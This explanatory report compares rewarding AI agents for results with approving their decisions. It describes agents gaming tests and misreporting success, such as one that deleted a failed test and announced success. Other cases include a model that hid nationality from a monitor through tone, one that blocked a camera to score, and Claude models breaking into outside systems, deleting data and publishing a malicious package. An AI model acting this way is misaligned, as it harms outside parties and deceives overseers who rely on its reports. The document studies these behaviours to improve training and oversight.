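4. The rater says whether the result revealed something the agent knew or could have found out. If so, the rater names it and adds a revised score.

Here is how three database jobs might look, with invented scores from 1 to 7:

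| Job | First score | Result | New fact about the decision | Revised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup and test | 6 | Disk fails, afternoon's orders lost | None | None |
| No backup or test | 2 | Change works | None | None |
| Log says "backup complete" | 6 | Disk fails, whole table lost | Backup file was empty | 2 |

The bad luck in the first job and the good luck in the second do not affect the scores. The assistant loses marks on the third job because it skipped a check it should have made.

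Hindsight can bias the rating again in the last step, because the rater now knows that the disk failed. The developer can reduce this risk by telling another rater the new fact, that the backup file was empty, but not that the disk failed.

The developer should also check some of the successful jobs for hidden facts. If raters open the backup file only after a disk fails, an assistant that makes empty backups will still score well whenever the disk doesn't fail.

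None of these studies tested the whole procedure. Among its parts, the evidence is strongest for giving raters the facts and the odds, and weak for any particular wording of the question. The procedure also takes more time, and some results arrive months later. A developer who can't apply the later steps to every job could apply them to a random sample, as long as it includes both successes and failures.

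## Rewarding results or approving decisions in capable agents

A developer who collects ratings in two stages has one rating for the decision and one for the result of each task, and can train on either. The choice matters most for agents that take hundreds of actions on a task. These agents have more ways to reach a good result, and a person has more steps to understand before they can approve the steps.

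### The case for rewarding results

Results are easy to collect when a program can check them. A test suite can grade a million attempts at a database change without anyone reading a log. Over that many attempts, luck mostly averages out, provided the score records how much damage each failure did and not just which attempt went better.

Rewarding results also lets a model find methods that its raters would never have suggested. Ought gives the example of MuZero, a program that reached expert level at Go, chess and shogi without human examples or built-in rules. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a move that an earlier program, AlphaGo, played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Top players thought the move was a blunder and understood only after the game that it was brilliant. A rater who had to approve it beforehand would probably have rejected it.

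The rules of Go define winning exactly, so a program that wins more often is better at Go. For most jobs, the check on results only approximates what people want, and training on that check rewards any method that passes it.

### How often agents cheat

Reward hacking means scoring well on the training signal without doing what it was meant to reward. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. The test counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that undermines that goal, or crosses a boundary.

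In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a build cache, a store of files that several teams share. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. It would have received full marks if graded only on free disk space.

These are the cheating rates for some of the 20 models. The figures for the Claude models and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

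| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8 |

The best rates are low enough to suggest that an agent can be capable without cheating often. But Gray Swan tests finished models, so its figures can't show which training choices led to the low rates.

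A low cheating rate on one test may not carry over to another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would count as accepted, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before any teammate had submitted anything. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94 per cent also cheated.

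Rejecting the cheat gave limited protection, as 34 per cent of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had turned it down. The habit also carried over to new problems with an empty record, where 70 per cent of agents cheated if they had earlier seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32 per cent of those that had not. These agents read examples rather than being trained on them, but the experiments show how strongly a model can respond to signs that only passing the check counts.

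Agents also cheat in everyday work. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2 per cent. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then announced, with a green tick, that it had converted the set. A user who rated that session on the closing report would have rewarded the agent for deleting the test.

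All such rates depend on noticing the cheating. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses a language model to look for actions that break a task's rules or go outside its scope, and treats its counts as minimums because the monitor misses some cases. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, plants shortcuts whose use a program can detect, so no judge is needed. The count is reliable for those shortcuts, but an agent might still find one that nobody planted.

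### What cheating in training does to later behaviour

Studies by Anthropic suggest that a model rewarded for particular tricks in training can learn to misbehave more broadly, so developers may not be able to solve the problem by fixing those tricks one at a time. The Decoder describes a 2025 experiment with a model that had learned to cheat during training. When researchers asked it to help write code for the safety study, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misaligned behaviour. Training on human feedback then made the model behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved when programming.

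The researchers had more success when they told the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable. According to IBTimes UK's *Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward*, this almost eliminated the wider misbehaviour, and Anthropic now uses the method in training Claude. What a model learns from a reward therefore seems to depend partly on whether the rewarded act broke a rule, which a score for the result alone doesn't record.

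In 2026, Anthropic tested models on a simulated hacking exercise that they could not complete honestly. They could succeed only by attacking an imitation of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. None of eight production Claude models attacked the site, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to be more willing to reward hack did so in 38 per cent of runs.

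That version had far more practice at cheating than a normal model would get, so 38 per cent isn't an estimate for ordinary training. The result does show that a badly checked task can cause harm well beyond that task.

OpenAI uses the term reward-seeking for a model that works out what its grader rewards and acts on that, regardless of what its designers intended. The grader could be a program that checks results or a person who approves decisions, so replacing one with the other changes what the model has to do to get a high score but doesn't remove the problem.

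### A disaster once in 1,000 jobs

Rewarding results can teach a bad habit even when nobody cheats and the check is accurate. Suppose a shortcut saves an assistant two hours per job, but once in 1,000 jobs it destroys a database that takes 5,000 hours to rebuild. The rebuilding averages five hours per job (5,000 divided by 1,000), which is more than the two hours saved, so the shortcut is a bad decision.

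The chance that 200 jobs in a row all escape the disaster is

0.999^200 ≈ 0.82

If developers each ran 200 jobs, about four in five would therefore see 400 hours saved and no harm. Training on those results would reward the shortcut. A developer who saw one disaster would calculate an average loss of 25 hours per job, five times the true figure. A developer would need to run about 3,000 jobs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one disaster.

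More data stops training from favouring a risky shortcut only if the score reflects how much damage a failure does. Suppose a job scores 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, with a deduction of 0.01 for the extra time careful work takes. A shortcut that ends in disaster once in 1,000 jobs averages 0.999, while a careful method that never fails averages 0.99. Over a million jobs, the shortcut would cause about 1,000 disasters, and training would still favour it.

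A rater who already knows how risky a shortcut is can give it a low grade the first time an assistant takes it, but that knowledge usually comes from records of results, such as other companies' accident reports.

### From approval-directed agents to MONA

In 2014 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents, which choose the action their overseer would rate most highly after careful thought, rather than the one they expect to lead to the best result. In 2022 Ought proposed applying a similar idea to long tasks by breaking them into steps that people can judge separately.

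Ought gives the example of finding out whether iron supplements would help a particular person. A system could clarify the question, search for studies, discard the badly designed ones and summarise the rest. A supervisor can check each step even if nobody will know for years whether the advice was right. Ought compares this with the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, not because they had watched many similar telescopes succeed.

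Ought admitted that training a whole system on one measure of success will almost always produce a better score on that measure. In image recognition and language processing, systems trained as a whole replaced earlier ones built from understandable parts. A commenter on the LessWrong version of Ought's post also suggested that people might do more good with their limited time by specifying the desired outcome better.

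Farquhar and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, turned approval into a specific training rule called MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval). In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns to choose the action that maximises

reward for this step + expected rewards for all later steps

Under MONA it learns to maximise

reward for this step + overseer's approval of this step

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. It resembles the advantage in the regret formula, except that the overseer judges it beforehand. The agent can still carry out a long plan, but only because the overseer understands how each step helps.

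The rule is meant to stop hacks that need several steps. Suppose an assistant writes the tests that will later determine whether its own database change passes. Ordinary training rewards the assistant for writing easy tests, because they help the change pass at the next step. MONA doesn't count that later pass when rewarding the test-writing step, so the assistant is rewarded for writing easy tests only if the overseer approves of them.

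### Three tests of MONA

Farquhar and colleagues' first experiment closely resembles that example. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote the program. Another model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. The program's score depended on how many of those ten tests it passed.

With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests and programs that did little more than pass them. Its measured reward was higher than that of the model trained with MONA, but its programs did worse on a separate set of good tests. This pattern held on average across ten training runs for each method. Both methods used the same scores, so the difference came only from whether later rewards counted towards earlier steps. The researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer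 at the start, because it was already too good at such problems for training to improve it much.

In the second test, the model rewrote each loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time.

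The model with ordinary training learned to signal an applicant's nationality through the tone of its summary. One applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When she was listed as Welsh, the model described her finances as sound. When the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, the model wrote a warning that she had very little disposable income. This model scored higher than was possible without using nationality, and its average penalty from the monitor stayed below 0.002 out of 1. The MONA model scored about as well as was possible without nationality, and changing the nationality didn't affect its decisions.

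The monitor may not have taught the model to hide the information. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, and the model still conveyed it through tone. They think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training.

In the third test, a simple agent moved two boxes around a grid. Pushing a box into a hole earned one point, each move subtracted 0.01 points, and a camera ended the task when it detected a box going in. With ordinary training, the agent used one box to block the camera and then pushed both into the hole. With MONA, it pushed in one box, as intended.

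In this test, the researchers also varied how many future steps counted in the agent's training. Looking further ahead made blocking the camera more likely. When they added random errors to the approval, the agent needed to look further ahead to do the job at all. Even with large errors, the agent did good work without cheating under some settings.

Farquhar and colleagues designed these small tests to bring out hacks of this kind, and the two language-model tasks had only two steps each. The tests show that the rule works as intended, but not how it would perform on a job with hundreds of actions.

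### Whether the approver should see consequences

In the shopping experiments, raters misjudged a chatbot until they saw what had happened, which seems to support the opposite of MONA. Farquhar and colleagues address this, arguing that showing overseers the simulated results of an action can bring multi-step hacks back.

They tested this with the loan task. They had a fixed copy of the decision maker finish the job and used its score as the approval, instead of asking a model to judge the summary. The agent soon learned to signal nationality to the fixed copy, even though it was still trained with MONA. Labelling steps by how often later attempts succeed, as developers do in mathematics, carries the same risk.

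The two sets of experiments showed different failures. The shopping chatbot lied within a single conversation, and MONA does not protect against this because it only removes the reward for hacks that take several steps. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent trained with MONA still has a reason to make the overseer think an action will turn out well. They recommend addressing this separately, for example by giving overseers better tools for checking.

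The MONA paper also ranks several ways of giving approval. In the safest, the overseer judges whether an action would help if the overseer had to finish the task, but this limits the agent to plans the overseer could carry out. In a less restrictive method, which the researchers expect will often be the right one, the overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues. At the other extreme, the overseer could wait for the final result and base approval on that, but MONA would then be the same as ordinary training and have no benefit.

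### What approval gives up

An agent trained on approval doesn't learn that an action is good if its overseer can't see why. Suppose an assistant proposes an unusual way of storing orders that would halve the number of failures. If the owner doesn't understand why it would help, the proposal gets a low mark, and the mark stays low even if the method later succeeds. Training on results would eventually reveal the benefit.

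Judging a plan is usually easier than inventing one, so the limit is looser than it appears. An overseer can also consult experts or spend weeks on one evaluation, since training doesn't need an immediate answer. Farquhar and colleagues think an agent could outperform people under these conditions, but they doubt it would find a move like AlphaGo's.

How much MONA loses depends on what the extra reward from ordinary training represents. In the programming test, MONA's score was lower but its programs were better. In the loan task, it gave up real accuracy that ordinary training had gained by breaking the rule. In Go, it would give up brilliant moves for no benefit, because nobody can win by fooling the scorer.

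Approving decisions also has a weakness, because an agent can win approval by writing its reasoning to please the grader.

In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the AI systems of the time, which they considered too weak and too easy to monitor for its benefits to outweigh its drawbacks. They made an exception for cases where even a few hidden failures would be unacceptable.

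### Judging agents by the evidence they had

In 2026 Anthropic had to judge agents that had done real damage. In four incidents, Claude models broke into outside companies' systems during security exercises. Each model had to find a secret piece of text, called a flag, on a practice target. The instructions didn't specify which systems were off limits. They said that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

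Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), covered three of the incidents. It treated them largely as operational failures, because the models often described the internet as simulated in their reasoning. In September, Anthropic published a fuller assessment of whether the evidence available to each model supported what it said. Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned with a bias towards continuing and had acted recklessly, to different degrees.

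| Model | Evidence it had | What it did | Anthropic's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Strong signs that the internet was real | Published a malicious software package, then used a leaked password to enter a company's database | Most concerning, because it explained the signs away |
| Internal research model | Mixed signs, mostly pointing to a real internet | Broke into an outside system, then stopped when it recognised a real company | Biased, but showed some concern about real effects |
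| Claude Opus 4.7 | Knew that the company was real, and had no evidence of permission | Downloaded user records and deleted an account | Reckless, because it didn't check whether it had permission |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Knew that its own target was out of reach | Took control of an outside machine | Less concerning, because it had repeatedly tried to quit |

The verdicts would be different if only results counted. Fifteen outside systems installed Mythos 5's package, but Anthropic believes that all of them belonged to security companies that deliberately test new packages in isolation. The public repository removed the package within an hour. Opus 4.7 took a real company's user data and altered the company's records. Opus 4.7 arguably did more damage, yet Anthropic was more troubled by Mythos 5. An automatic check for the flag would have rewarded any of the four break-ins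 that found it.

The research model's good ending is also weaker evidence about the model than it seems. When Anthropic reran the model from the moment it recognised the real company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of runs. It might have stopped later in some of the others, but a rater who saw only the original run would have credited it with restraint it seldom showed.

The evidence counts in favour of the early Opus 4.6. It had accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but another configuration error stopped the quit command from working, and it tried to quit seven more times. This doesn't excuse the break-in that followed, but Anthropic was partly responsible for the failure.

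Anthropic's investigators knew that the internet was real, so hindsight could have made the warning signs look plainer to them than they were. One of their methods partly guards against this. They showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence alone, without the history, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies called 79 per cent of the pieces signs of a real system. During the incident, only 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions were followed by reasoning in which it clearly drew that conclusion. The comparison isn't quite fair, because nobody had asked the original the question directly.

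Anthropic was also judging its own product. It has given METR, an independent evaluation group, access to the records for a separate investigation.

Later tests separated conduct from harm more clearly. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. Nobody was hurt, so a grader who counted only real damage would rate all three models the same. Their conduct is still hard to grade, because they took these actions only after concluding, correctly this time, that the people or systems involved were fake.

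### Combining checks of results with judgments of conduct

Developers can combine the two signals, for example with a rubric-based reward. A grader, usually a language model, scores an attempt against a written list of criteria, which can cover both the result and the agent's conduct.

How a rubric combines its points matters as much as what it gives points for. Suppose a rubric gives 10 points for a working database, 5 for finishing within an hour and 3 for a backup and test. A careful assistant takes too long to earn the speed points and gets 13. A careless one gets 15 when the change works and nothing the one time in 20 that it fails, for an average of 14.25. Training on this rubric would teach the assistant to skip the backup and test, even though the rubric gives points for them.

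The developer could instead give no points to an assistant that takes an unreasonable risk, even when the job succeeds. This requires a grader who can tell which risks were unreasonable given what the assistant knew.

Anthropic's training of Mythos 5 shows how such a mixture can go wrong. The company built some tasks that were impossible because of a legitimate obstacle, and rewarded the model only for accepting failure without trying to get round it. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and a second version without them, whose rewards also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, it did only slightly worse on safety tests, and Anthropic released it.

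Anthropic now thinks it was a mistake to leave those tasks out. In a later experiment, it took a copy of the model from midway through training and continued training it with a wider range of such tasks. An automated grader scored biased reasoning in simulated exercises from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst. The midway copy averaged 5.2, the released model 4.1, and the version trained with the extra tasks 2.8.

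The employees' preference is understandable, because a clarifying question is a precaution, like testing a database change, and seems unnecessary whenever the answer turns out to be yes. Anthropic doesn't say that penalizing these questions caused the later problems, and its comparison can't separate the effect of the penalty from that of the missing tasks.

Anthropic has also been removing training tasks that reward cheating, and it runs more checks on its models' behavior during training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 4 was the first model family whose alignment the company assessed during training.

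### Measuring decisions without a record of results

In its investigation, Anthropic also tested decisions without waiting for their consequences. Researchers changed one fact in the record of an incident, let the model continue from there, and checked whether its choice changed, since a good decision maker should respond to facts that matter.

Opus 4.7 changed its behaviour when given information about permission. In reruns of the original record, it went on to engage with the real company's website about 69 per cent of the time. This fell to about 23 per cent, nearly all of it harmless reading, when the researchers added a banner saying that access was not permitted. An explicit note from the operator reduced it to zero.

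Mythos 5 changed its behaviour much less. Just before committing to the malicious package, it said the target might be real in about 11 per cent of runs, rising to about 88 per cent when it had stronger evidence that the internet was real. But it acted outside its permitted environment in about 45 per cent of runs with or without that evidence. Only an unmistakable statement that the system was live stopped it from uploading the package by that route. A rater who read only the model's reasoning would have seen a large improvement, even though its behaviour had barely changed.

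This method needs no record of outcomes, but someone has to decide which facts should matter. The edited records can also seem artificial to the model, and the earlier misbehaviour in them may encourage more.

*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) proposes a more general measure, which estimates how consistently an agent picks options with high expected utility. An option's expected utility is the average value of its possible results, weighted by how likely the decision maker thinks each one is. Helzner uses the same logistic curve that developers use for raters' choices, but replaces the gap in scores between two options with the gap in their expected utility, multiplied by a number α.

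The number α is the agent's sensitivity. If α is zero, the agent chooses at random. If A is better by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, an agent with an α of 5 picks it 73 per cent of the time, and one with an α of 20 picks it 98 per cent of the time. Luck doesn't affect the measure, which uses only the options and the choices.

Helzner tried the measure on two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with insurance claims and with bets on coloured balls in urns. He varied temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more or less random, and found a clear effect on α in two of the four combinations of model and task. The measure also requires many choices from an agent, so it can describe the agent but can't grade a single job.

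It has a deeper limitation as a training target, because the expected utilities come from the agent's own beliefs and values, which Helzner found hard to pin down from a realistic number of choices. An assistant certain that untested database changes never fail could skip every backup and still get a perfect score for consistency. To show that its belief is wrong, somebody has to count how often such changes fail.
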